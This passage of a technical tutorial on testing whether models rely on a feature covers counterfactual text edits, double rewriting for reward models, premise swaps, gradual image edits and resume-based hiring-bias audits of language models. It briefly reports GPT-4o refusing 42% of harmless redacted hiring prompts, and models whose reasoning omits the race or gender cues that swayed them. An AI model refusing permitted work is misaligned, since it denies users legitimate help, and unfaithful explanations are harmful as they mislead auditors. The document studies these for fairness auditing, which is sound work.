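To change a property of text, an auditor has to rewrite the sentence, and the rewrite can change more than intended. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole process for text classifiers. Its main test case is natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label).

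Ravuru and Srivastava define each feature as a short program that returns true or false on any input. One program checks whether the hypothesis contains a listed word such as "never", "no" or "not". The language model GPT-4o proposed 625 candidate features after reading examples from the MNLI training set without their labels. Ravuru and Srivastava removed faulty and duplicate programs, kept features that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data, and selected ten. They then ran the following test on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they had trained on MNLI.

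1. Select inputs where the program returns true.
2. Ask GPT-4o for a minimal edit that removes the feature but preserves the relation between the two sentences.
3. Run the program again to confirm that it now returns false.
4. Ask a different language model, Qwen3-32B, whether the correct label is still the same. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback, up to a fixed limit.
5. Run the classifier on both versions and compute

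$$\Delta p_j=p(y_k\mid x_j^{\text{edited}})-p(y_k\mid x_j),$$

where $y_k$ is the label associated with the feature.

A feature counts as exploited if the average $\Delta p$ is below −3 percentage points, a paired t-test gives p < 0.01, and removing the feature lowers the probability of the associated label. The third condition is redundant because an average below −3 points already means that the probability fell.

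Nine of the ten features met these conditions on BERT and six did on RoBERTa, and the same features met them in three training runs of each model. The table shows five of the ten. The shifts appear to come from BERT itself, because swapping the three features that only BERT exploited shifted RoBERTa by less than 3 points.

| Feature | Associated label | Distinct pairs | Average shift (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
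|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared by both sentences | entailment | 106 | −15.0 | exploited | exploited |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 421 | −7.9 | exploited | exploited |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 78 | −6.8 | exploited | not exploited |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning in the two sentences | contradiction | 47 | −10.1 | exploited | not exploited |
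| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 27 | −7.4 | not exploited | not exploited |

In a second task, detecting toxic comments, all ten selected features met the conditions on both models. In a third task, classifying reviews as positive or negative, none of the five features on one dataset or the eight on another met the conditions with BERT.

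### Why a rejected feature may still be in use

The pipeline demands strong evidence before it reports a feature as exploited, so a rejection is not the same as passing an equivalence test.

In the clearest case, the last row of the table, removing the feature lowered the contradiction probability by 7.4 points on average, more than for one of the features that did count as exploited. It failed the significance test because there were only 27 pairs, which gave p = 0.113 in the BERT run that Ravuru and Srivastava report in detail. They estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. That figure is consistent with a 5% significance level, but at the 1% level the pipeline requires, the chance is about 15%.

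Ravuru and Srivastava nevertheless consider the result consistent with the model truly ignoring the feature, because the standardized effect was small and the confidence interval included zero. The result is also consistent with heavy use of the feature, since the average change of −7.4 points and the reported t-statistic of −1.64 give a 90% interval from about −15 points to just above zero. An equivalence test with their own 3-point threshold as the margin would be inconclusive. Because the changes vary so much, the auditor would need roughly 520 pairs for an 80% chance of passing such a test, even if the true effect were zero.

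The same problem affects the features to which RoBERTa is said to be "immune". One of them, a conjunction in the premise combined with "never" or "always" in the hypothesis, had a t-statistic of −1.67 on 75 pairs, so the lower end of the 90% interval is about twice the estimate. If the estimated shift were −2 points, it would be within the threshold, but the data would also allow a shift of −4.

The direction requirement also makes the pipeline miss some features that the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier has learned to lower the probability of contradiction when it sees "never". Removing the word raises that probability, so the pipeline excludes the feature even though the classifier responds to it. Effects of opposite sign on different inputs can also cancel out when averaged.

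In the sentiment experiments, the average shifts were tiny, −0.26 and −0.67 points, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifiers had learned to ignore these word-level correlations. But the features were words such as "terrible" and "excellent", and the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment. If an edit replaces "terrible" with "dreadful", a classifier that counts negative words gives the same answer, even though it relies on such words. The test therefore shows that BERT doesn't depend on the listed words when synonyms replace them, but it can't show that those words have no influence when they appear. In another experiment on the same film reviews, erasing the internal directions associated with eight of these features reduced accuracy from 92% to 72%. This intervention is much cruder, but the result is consistent with a classifier that relies on what the words express.

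Seven of the twenty sentiment features were not tested because too few inputs contained them. A reader who sees only the list of exploited features could easily assume these seven are harmless.

### Effects that come from the edit

An edit can also make a model appear to use a feature that it ignores. Ravuru and Srivastava had a human reviewer check 100 accepted edits. The feature was gone in 98 of them and the correct label was unchanged in 94, but for natural language inference the label was unchanged in 45 of 50. The other five were borderline cases in which the edit softened the meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely".

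Even a few such failures could produce a false positive. Suppose a perfect classifier uses the meaning of both sentences and gives no special weight to negation. If 10% of the edits change the correct answer from contradiction to neutral, its contradiction probability falls from 1 to 0 on those pairs, so the average shift is −10 points. With 421 pairs, the t-statistic would be about −6.8. The pipeline would label the feature as exploited, with numbers close to BERT's actual result for negation words (−7.9 points and a t-statistic of −5.75).

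Edits that changed the correct answer probably don't explain most of the findings. On a more lenient reading, all 50 edits preserved the label, and real classifiers don't move from 1 to 0 whenever a sentence softens slightly. RoBERTa was also tested on exactly the same edits as BERT. If the edits for the three features that only BERT exploited had often changed the correct answer, the predictions of RoBERTa, the more accurate model, should have changed at least as much. The comparison provides no such evidence for the six features that both models exploited.

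An edit can also remove several features at once. When more than one feature was present, GPT-4o removed them together, so Ravuru and Srivastava call the measured effect an upper bound on what each contributes. This holds only if the features shift the prediction in the same direction. In the toxicity task, removing interjections along with other features lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 24.3 points. When GPT-4o removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.068).

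Checking an edit with a program is more reliable than asking a language model whether the feature is present. Qwen3-32B's answers matched the exact answer 94% of the time overall, and 85% of the time when the feature combined several conditions. But a program can miss cases its author didn't plan for. The negation program splits the hypothesis at spaces and looks for exact matches in lower case, so it doesn't recognize "Never" or "never," with a comma. An edit that only added a comma would pass the program's check with the negation still there. It's a good idea to have a person read a sample of the edits for failures of this sort, though the human check found few.

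### Rewriting twice

Language models often tidy up a text while editing it. If a model corrects typos whenever it changes the tone of a review, comparing the original with the rewrite measures the effect of both changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite instead. The model has then edited both texts, so the side effects should cancel.

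They developed the method for reward models, which score a language model's responses and which developers use to train language models toward better ones. Let $w_i$ be 1 if response $y_i$ has the attribute under test, such as positive sentiment, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ be the rewrite of $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w$, and let $R$ be the reward. For the $n_1$ responses that have the attribute, the estimated effect is

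$$\hat\tau_1=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\Big[R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)\big)\Big],$$

and for the $n_0$ responses without it,

$$\hat\tau_0=\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\Big[R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big)\Big].$$

The overall estimate is the average of the two, weighted by $n_1$ and $n_0$. Both formulas subtract the reward without the attribute from the reward with it.

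Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under two assumptions.

- The editor's side effects follow the same distribution whichever way it changes the attribute. For example, it is as likely to fix typos when it makes a review negative as when it makes one positive.
- The reward is a sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and on whatever the editor never alters, and one that depends on the side effects.

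Suppose the reward can be written as $A(w)+B(\xi)$, where $w$ is the attribute's value and $\xi$ stands for everything the editor may alter by accident. The difference between the two rewrites' rewards is then $A(1)-A(0)$ plus a difference between two values of $B$. Under the first assumption, those two values have the same average, so on average only the effect of the attribute is left.

Reber and colleagues give a numerical example of this cancellation. They tested whether a film review's reward depends on the review starting with a vowel, which should not affect it. They put typos into 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, fixed the typos without being asked, and the reward rose to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote the text to start with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing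 the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel changes the reward by $-7.6-(-5.6)=-2$. Comparing the two rewrites gives $-5.6-(-5.6)=0$.

The same pattern held across the dataset. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate and a simple comparison of average rewards with and without the attribute both became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. They also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, where they expected length to have almost no effect. When they selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated, the simple comparison changed a great deal, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, and the double-rewrite estimate didn't move.

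The correction also changed the estimates for reward models in actual use. The simple method gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, and smaller ones for sentiment. One of the models was designed to reduce several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for long answers. The double rewriting results suggest that this model reduced the length bias less than the simple comparison implies, and that it may have started to penalize complexity.

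### How rewriting twice can still go wrong

If the first assumption fails, the method can create or hide an effect. Suppose the editor adds ten more words when making a text positive than when making one negative, and the reward model adds 0.1 points per word. If the reward model ignores sentiment, the measured effect of positive sentiment will still be 1 point. If it penalizes positive sentiment by 1 point, the two effects cancel and the measured effect is zero.

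Side effects that build up with every rewrite cause a different error. If each pass makes a text more formal and the reward model scores formal text higher, the added formality always raises the second rewrite's score relative to the first's. This raises $\hat\tau_1$ and lowers $\hat\tau_0$ by the same amount. The errors cancel in the overall estimate when the two groups are the same size, and cancel only partly otherwise.

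The second assumption matters most when the claim is that a model ignores the feature. Suppose a version of model R uses the feature only in a rare context, texts with typos. The editor removes the typos in its first pass, so both rewrites are clean and the model ignores the feature in both. The estimated effect is zero, even though the feature decides the answer on the original texts. Double rewriting corrects for the editor's changes, but it tests the model only on text the editor has produced.

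The estimate is also an average of signed changes, so a zero supports only the weakest meaning of "ignores". An auditor who already has the rewrites can look at the individual differences too, but has to separate real effects from noise caused by side effects that cancel only on average.

Reber and colleagues suggest checking the edits by reversing them. If the editor changed only the attribute, this should restore the original distribution of rewards. When they changed the sentiment of chatbot responses and then changed it back, the distribution had shifted, so the rewrites must have altered something else. They also recommend reading the rewritten texts. GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it, and some texts had no sentiment to reverse. After two rewrites, a neutral question about whether clothes should be "always the same size" became one about clothes being "annoyingly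 the same size".

### Replacing a whole part of the input

Sometimes the feature is an entire part of the input. For example, an auditor may suspect that a natural language inference model ignores the premise and predicts the label from the hypothesis alone. This is plausible because in many datasets the hypotheses contain clues to the label, such as words like "no" that people used more often when writing contradictions.

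In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) test this without rewriting text. They take an input for which the model predicts entailment or contradiction, replace the premise with one from a randomly chosen example, and run the model again. Two unrelated sentences should almost always get the neutral label, so a model that uses the premise should change its prediction. They repeat this with five random premises per input and report how often the prediction changes, which they call attentiveness and which is 0% for a model that uses only the hypothesis.

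A change in the model's output means the opposite of what it means in the tests above, because here the correct answer should change. The method therefore assumes that random pairs are unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 pairs by hand in each of ten datasets, which covered inference, paraphrase detection, reading comprehension, and questions about images. The assumption held for 92% to 100% of the pairs.

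Elazar and colleagues found that reliance on part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. They also found that GPT-3 became less attentive as they added more worked examples to its prompt, even though its test accuracy improved. Adding randomly paired examples to the training data often made models more attentive.

A score near zero is fairly strong evidence that the model ignores the premise, because swapping in an unrelated premise is a large change. However, the score counts only changes in the predicted class, so it misses smaller changes in probability, and it excludes inputs for which the model first predicted neutral. For example, a model could ignore the premise when the hypothesis contains "not" and use it otherwise. If the model first predicted neutral on most of the inputs where it uses the premise, the score would understate that use.

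### Gradual edits to images

Modern image-editing models can change a property from a written instruction, such as "change the fur color to black". *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2026) uses such a model to change the property in many small steps instead of all at once.

The editor is a diffusion model, which produces an image by repeatedly predicting the noise in a noisy version and removing it. At each step it makes one prediction with the instruction $c$ and one without it, and combines them as

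$$\bar e(z,c)=e(z,\varnothing)+s\,\big[e(z,c)-e(z,\varnothing)\big],$$

where $z$ is the noisy image and $e$ is the predicted noise. The number $s$ controls how strongly the result follows the instruction. Raising it gradually produces a series of images in which, for instance, a light-furred dog becomes darker and darker. Penzel and Denzler run the classifier on every image and average the size of the slope over the $m$ steps:

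$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\partial f(I_{x_j})}{\partial x}\right| .$$

Here $I_{x_j}$ is the image at step $j$, and the slope comes from the differences between neighboring outputs. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by about one percentage point per step. With only two images, the score is the absolute change in a single swap. To distinguish a systematic response from noise, a permutation test shuffles the order of the outputs 10,000 times and compares the real score with the scores from the shuffled outputs.

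A graded change can reveal an effect that a single swap misses. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a model that estimates age from a photograph. As a young person's hair goes from brown to gray, the model may predict an older age. As the hair goes from gray to white, the prediction may return to "young", because some young people dye their hair platinum blond. If the probability of "young" goes from 0.9 to 0.4 and back to 0.9, swapping brown for white leaves the prediction unchanged.

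Researchers observed this kind of effect with real photographs. They placed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and measured how well the image model CLIP matched each picture to the right description. The match was best when the toy stood sideways and worst when it faced toward or away from the camera. Comparing only the front and back views would have shown little effect of orientation.

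The score can miss differences that the whole curve shows. Penzel and Denzler trained three classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs: one on ordinary data, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. For one picture of a light dog, the fur-color scores were almost the same, at 0.0099, 0.0109 and 0.0110 respectively, but only the two models with biased training data changed their answer as the fur darkened. The average scores over all the dark cats in the test set differed more clearly, at 0.0015, 0.0047 and 0.0031. Even the model trained on ordinary data responded to fur color, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a model ignores a property just because nobody planted a correlation with it.

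Changing the background also had a statistically significant effect on all three models for that picture, although the lowest score was only 0.00006, which adds up to about half a percentage point over 91 steps. An auditor who wants to show non-use should compare the largest change anywhere along the series with the margin.

The score can also miss very rapid changes. The usual slope calculation at a step uses the outputs just before and just after it. If the outputs alternate between 0 and 1, those two are always equal, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the ends. Penzel and Denzler's supplementary material avoids this problem in a similar example by using differences between consecutive outputs.

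Edited images need checking as much as rewritten text does. When the researchers asked the editor to change only the background, it mostly changed the cat in one case and replaced the dog with a different subject in another. They switched to a simple brightness filter that acted mainly near the picture's edges. The filter sometimes affected the animal too, which they suspect is why the model trained on ordinary data mistook a few dogs for cats.

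Failed edits can hide effects too. The model trained on dark cats scored 0.012 on ten dark cats whose edits the researchers had confirmed by eye, compared with 0.0047 over all the dark cats. This is partly because the fur changed color at different points in different series, which flattens the average curve. But an edit that leaves the fur dark also contributes a change of zero, and an auditor who doesn't look at the images will count it as evidence that the model ignores fur color.

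Pasting in the feature gives more control when it is a separate object. In a well-known dataset of skin photographs, colorful patches appear next to harmless moles but not next to melanomas. Penzel and Denzler added such patches to melanoma images, gradually raising their opacity from 0 to 1. For one network architecture, the score was 0.0053 after training on data with patches and 0.0006 after training on data without them. As the patches became more opaque, the model trained on data with patches began to classify the melanomas as harmless.

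They also tracked the effect of gray hair on a single image while several networks were training. In one network, DenseNet121, the score rose and fell sharply from one pass over the training data to the next, even late in training, although the network classified the original image correctly throughout. Passing a swap test is therefore weak evidence about how the model will behave after further training, so the auditor has to repeat the test.

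### What each variant costs

The table gives the work per input. The number of inputs needed depends on the margin and on the rarest kind of use the auditor wants to detect.

| Variant | Edits per input | Checks | Model runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table field with $V$ values | $V-1$, by script | confirm that the values are valid | $V$ |
| Formal proof | none | solver time, exponential in the worst case | none |
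| Single text edit | one accepted edit, sometimes after several attempts | a program and a second language model, plus a human sample | 2 |
| Double rewrite | 2 | a human sample | 2, or 3 to compare rewards with the original |
| Random replacement of one part | 5, by script | 50 pairs per dataset by hand | 6 |
| Gradual image edit | up to 92 | look at the series | up to 92 |

Edits written by a language model are cheap. Ravuru and Srivastava spent $9.54 on one full run for natural language inference. Writing the edits cost $6.89 of that, and having Qwen3-32B check them cost $0.23. They reused the same edits for both classifiers and all training runs. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, about a quarter of a cent per review. Gradual image edits need far more computation, since the finest series Penzel and Denzler describe has 92 images for each original.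 The shuffling test needs no extra model runs because it reuses the recorded outputs.

Human checking is harder to reduce. The 27 pairs for the feature that neither BERT nor RoBERTa exploited came from 55 accepted edits, many of which shared an original sentence with other edits. More edits of those originals would have cost a few cents but added no independent cases. An equivalence test needs about 520 pairs. To reach that number, the auditor would have to find more sentences with the feature, which occurs in about 1% of the contradictions in the data, and have someone confirm that the edits preserve their meaning.

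## Choosing the contexts and carriers to test

A model that uses the feature can pass even a flawless swap test if the auditor runs it only in contexts where the model doesn't use the feature, or changes only one of several carriers. Carriers are the parts of the input that convey the feature's value. The context is everything else in the input, which for a language model includes the instructions in the prompt. In the toy world, the carriers of the hospital are the tag $t$ and its copies, the border $b$ and the font $g$.

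The table gives the share of natural inputs on which each swap changes the prediction.

| Model | $t$ alone | $t$ and $b$ | $t$, $b$ and $g$ | $t$ alone, where $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| T | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| R | 2% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| M | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

On collected data, swapping the tag alone never changes model M's output, but swapping any two or all three of the carriers always does. Model R's output changes only where $k=1$. Testing more contexts doesn't help the auditor detect M's dependence on the feature, and neither does swapping more carriers for R, so a test has to cover both contexts and carriers.

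### How context changed the result of a hiring test

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They used 111 real resumes and changed the name and pronouns to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

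In the simple version of the test, the race gap in interview rates was below 2 points for all seven models, averaged over the four instructions. GPT-4o had a larger gender gap, favoring women by nearly 4 points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows averages calculated from their raw results with Meta as the company. A positive gap favors Black candidates.

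| Model | Race gap, simple (points) | Race gap, Meta details (points) | Share interviewed, simple | Share interviewed, Meta details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
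| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

The wording of the anti-bias instruction mattered too. With the same Meta text, Mistral's gap ranged from 4.1 to 14.9 points across the four instructions.

The effect of one change to the prompt also depended on another. When the models had to give brief reasoning before answering, the gap with the Meta text was about zero for Gemini and 2.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates raised these gaps to 7.4 and 7.8 points. In Karvonen and Marks's figures, GPT-4o had a gap of nearly 4 points without this instruction and 4.6 with it, although they describe the reasoning condition as showing no measurable bias.

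Whenever gaps appeared, they favored Black and female candidates. Deleting the diversity-related phrases from the Meta text left gaps of similar size. The models' explanations did not help reveal the problem. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4's decision flipped on 63 resumes, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Part of the increase may reflect the lower interview rates. If a model accepts 87% of candidates, most of them score far enough above its threshold that a small shift doesn't change the decision. When it accepts 40%, more candidates are close to the threshold. But this can't explain the whole change in Mistral. If resume scores followed a bell curve and race shifted them equally in both settings, the gap would have grown from 1.9 to about 3.4 points, but it grew to 11.6. An auditor can reduce the problem by recording the probability of "yes" as well as the answer, or by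 choosing cases on which the model is undecided.

### Tests on later models

Developers released the models in this study between mid-2024 and May 2025. *Biases in the Blind Spot* is the closest to a replication. It tested seven models on the same resume dataset, including three that were new to it (GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and QwQ-32B), and reports effects that favor Black candidates by about 3 to 5 points and women by similar amounts.

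*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of short candidate profiles that differed only in the name, with the same instructions throughout. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored White-associated names by 2.1 points. The newer models either favored Black-associated names, by up to 3 points, or showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had a non-significant gap of 0.14 points.

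That result is hard to interpret as non-use, because Karvonen and Marks also found small gaps before they added detail to the prompt. Many changes in individual decisions also cancel out in the average. Llama-3.1-8B had a net gap of 3 points, but its two answers differed in 15% of pairs.

Context may even affect which group a model favors. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small models on job postings with different wording. Competitive, dominance-oriented wording lowered the recommendation scores of female candidates, and cooperative wording partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The gender effect is harder to attribute to wording because the job titles also changed, while they stayed fixed in the race comparison.

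None of these three studies repeated the change from a sparse to a detailed prompt on a 2026 model, so it is unclear how strongly that change affects current systems.

### When the name is the only carrier

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 resumes in the standard Japanese format, each shown under 12 male and 12 female names. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models scored resumes with female names 0.162 points higher on average.

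The researchers then tried two remedies. Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender changed the gap by −0.023 points, which was not statistically significant. Replacing the name with a placeholder reduced the gap by 0.135 points, from 0.139 to nearly zero, in four models. They excluded GPT-4o from this analysis because it refused 42% of the redacted prompts.

The 95% interval for the instruction's effect runs from −0.068 to 0.021. The instruction might therefore have reduced the gap by up to two-fifths, but the data are incompatible with it removing the gap entirely.

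The result for removing the name follows almost entirely from the design. The male and female versions of each resume differed only in the name, so removing it made the two prompts identical, and any remaining difference had to be noise, as Hoffstedde and colleagues point out. The experiment does show that the models respond to the name when the prompt includes it, and that this instruction doesn't prevent that.

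Testing names in one set of prompts can't show that the name is the main carrier of gender in other prompts. A real resume might mention a women's college, a men's sports team or maternity leave. Removing the name would leave these in place, and the model could still respond to them.

The redacted prompts also provide a measure of noise. Even with random sampling switched off, the two scores differed in 17% of the pairs of identical prompts.

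### Other carriers of the same information

Karvonen and Marks tested a different carrier by adding one line, membership in a college's alumni technology network, to anonymized resumes. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, both historically Black, to signal a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory, in the same two cities, to signal a White one. With the Meta text, the average gap in favor of the historically Black colleges was 7.6 points for both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B and between 2 and 3 points for the other two models tested, an effect that swapping only names would miss.

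Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the college may also signal prestige or academic focus. Their best evidence that race is involved comes from editing the models' internal activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model reads the text.

1. Run the model on a separate set of synthetic decision prompts and average its activations for each group, such as Black and White candidates.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $u$ for race, and the same steps give one for gender.
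3. Calculate $m$, the midpoint between the two groups along $u$.
4. When the model reads a resume, move every activation $v$ to that midpoint:

$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-m\big)\,u .$$

Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the component of $v$ along $u$. The edit applies to both directions, at every layer and every position in the text.

The remaining gaps, averaged over the four instructions, were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5, including in the college test. The directions came from other prompts that didn't involve these colleges, so this suggests that the college line affected decisions partly through the models' representation of race.

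However, the edit also changes other things. With the Meta text, Gemma-3 12B interviewed 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of all candidates after it. If the edit had only neutralized race and gender, we would expect a rate between the first two. Some single instructions also produce larger gaps than the averages, including one of 5.4 points in favor of women. Patching, which replaces chosen activations with those from another input, allows a more targeted check.

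Carriers of the same information can differ in how much they affect a model's output. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For two of them, the gender difference in recommended pay was about twice as large when pronouns signaled gender as when first names did. The direction of the gender difference also depended on the question. The models were generally more willing to hire women, but most recommended paying them less.

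### Carriers that can replace one another

The order in which an auditor removes carriers can make one of them look more important than it is. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) varied the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies on Singaporean resumes without names. They removed these carriers in a fixed order, with languages last, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess the candidate's background. They scored the guesses with F1, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1.

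For ethnicity, the score was about 0.97 as long as the languages remained, and 0.13 without them. The procedure never tested the other carriers without languages, so these scores don't show that only languages matter. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) ran that test in an Australian setting by listing English as the only language on all 620 resumes. Nine models still identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the remaining text gave explicit cues. When the cues were subtle, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

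The toy world has the same problem in a simple form. The tag, border and font each reveal the hospital, so whichever one the auditor removes last will appear to be the only one that matters.

Weak carriers can also add up. In Tan and colleagues' test, the score for guessing gender was 0.47 with languages alone. Adding activities raised it to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98.

A model that can identify someone's background doesn't necessarily use it in a decision. When Chen and Xiao asked for suitability scores out of 100, they found that any common difference between minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points. But when Tan and colleagues had models compare each resume with a neutral version, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by about 6.5 points on average. Guessing tests are therefore useful for listing carriers, but the auditor still has to swap the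 carriers and measure the decision.

The answer format also affects the result. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two resumes and forbade ties, the models in one comparison selected the other group's candidates at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time. Under forced choice the models often picked whichever resume came first, so an auditor should run each pair in both orders and allow ties if the real system does.

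### Sampling by context

If the auditor knows which contexts might matter, the simplest approach is to sample each one separately. The zero-flip bound requires 299 clean pairs per context to support a claim that fewer than 1% of predictions flip in each, so ten contexts require 2,990 pairs. The auditor can then estimate the overall flip rate by weighting each context's flip rate by how often that context occurs.

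Finding the inputs may take more work than running the model on them. Since $k=1$ on only 2% of inputs, the auditor would have to look through about 15,000 to find 299. Setting $k$ to 1 artificially takes less work, but then someone has to check that the resulting inputs are realistic.

Prompt details are easier to vary, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four anti-bias instructions, three companies, two answer formats and two levels of selectivity make 48 prompts, which take 21,312 runs per model with 111 resumes and four combinations of race and gender. Varying one detail at a time would take far fewer runs, but it could miss combinations like the one Karvonen and Marks found, in which reasoning reduced the gap and selectivity restored it.

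When the important contexts are unknown, the auditor can group similar inputs automatically and sample from every group. *Biases in the Blind Spot* sorts its inputs into ten clusters by meaning, starts with 20 inputs from each and doubles the number at every stage. It stops early if the evidence of an effect is strong or if a significant result has become very unlikely, which saves about a third of the model calls. But a test that stops because significance is unlikely can't count as a pass. Clustering may also fail to separate the contexts that matter. If the inputs with $k=1$ are spread evenly over all ten clusters, sampling by cluster finds them no faster than random sampling.

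### Searching for the worst context

The auditor can search for contexts in which the feature has the largest effect by measuring the effect in a set of starting contexts, varying those with the largest effects, and repeating. Testing 100 contexts with 50 pairs each takes 10,000 model runs, plus the work of writing the contexts.

The largest effect found in a search usually overstates the true effect because of chance. Suppose the model ignores the feature, but noise flips its answer in 2% of pairs in every context. If the auditor searches 100 contexts with 50 pairs each, at least one context has an 83% chance of showing four or more flips, a rate of at least 8%. The auditor therefore has to retest the selected context on new pairs. Testing 299 new pairs adds 598 runs.

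A confirmed effect disproves the claim that the model ignores the feature, if the context belongs to the population in the claim. Finding no effect is weaker evidence. Model R gives no partial response that could guide a search toward $k=1$. The right value of one bit is easy to find by trial and error, but if the model used the tag only for one setting of 20 bits, the search might have to try more than a million settings.

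### Swapping carriers one at a time and together

With $m$ carriers, there are $2^m-1$ combinations to swap, which is seven for the three carriers in the toy world but 1,023 for ten. An option with fewer swaps is to swap each carrier alone, then all of them together, then all except one, leaving out each in turn. This takes $2m+1$ swaps per input, or 21 for ten carriers. It would detect a model that takes a majority vote of five carriers, although it wouldn't reveal that three are enough to change the output.

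A joint swap can't replace single swaps. Suppose a model outputs the core signal $c$ when the tag and border agree, and its opposite when they disagree. The tag and border always agree on natural data, so the model is as accurate there as model I. Swapping both never changes its output, but swapping either one alone always does.

Joint swaps also require a complete enough list of carriers. If a model takes the majority of five copies of a feature and the auditor knows about only two, swapping both leaves the prediction unchanged. Adding a carrier to a joint swap requires more editing and checking, but no extra model run.

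### Testing both directions

Adding a feature can have a different effect from removing it. Suppose a model outputs 1 if an image's tag or border is 1. If both are 1, changing the tag to 0 does nothing because the border is still 1, but if both are 0, changing the tag to 1 changes the output. Ravuru and Srivastava's text edits only removed features, so a test of that kind would miss this model's dependence on the tag.

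For a two-valued field in a table, a random sample usually covers both directions of change, so the auditor only needs to report them separately. For text, adding a feature and removing it require separate editing instructions and checks, so testing both directions on equally many inputs roughly doubles the editing work.

### When a joint swap changes the question

Swapping only the tag tests whether the model responds to the tag. Swapping the tag, border and font together tests whether it responds to the hospital through any of them. The joint swap comes closer to testing whether a patient would have received the same prediction at the other hospital.

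Some carriers also contain information that the model ought to use. Tan and colleagues note that membership in a robotics club may signal technical skill as well as gender. If the auditor changes the name, pronouns and club together and the decision flips, the model may have responded to gender, to evidence of skill, or to both. The auditor can look for a replacement club that signals the same skill, as Karvonen and Marks tried to by choosing colleges of comparable standing. If no good match exists, it is better to leave the club out of the joint swap and report its effect separately. The claim then has to list the club among the parts that stayed fixed, since the model may still infer gender from it.

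## Removing or inpainting the feature at test time

A removal test compares the model's output with and without the tag, whereas a swap test replaces one hospital's tag with another's. To remove the tag, the tester has to choose something to put in its place, because most models can't accept an input with missing values. A convolutional network, for example, slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels.

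The choice of fill can determine the result. The table shows what happens to model T, which outputs the tag and uses nothing else, when the tester fills the tag but leaves the border and font unchanged.

| Fill | What the tester can find out | Flip rate of model T |
|---|---|---|
| Other real value (a swap, for comparison) | whether the output changes between real values | 100% |
| Constant value | whether the output changes when every input has this one value | 50% |
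| Blur | whether the model needs the detail that blurring destroys | 0% if the tag stays readable |
| Random noise | whether the output changes when meaningless content replaces the tag | 50% |
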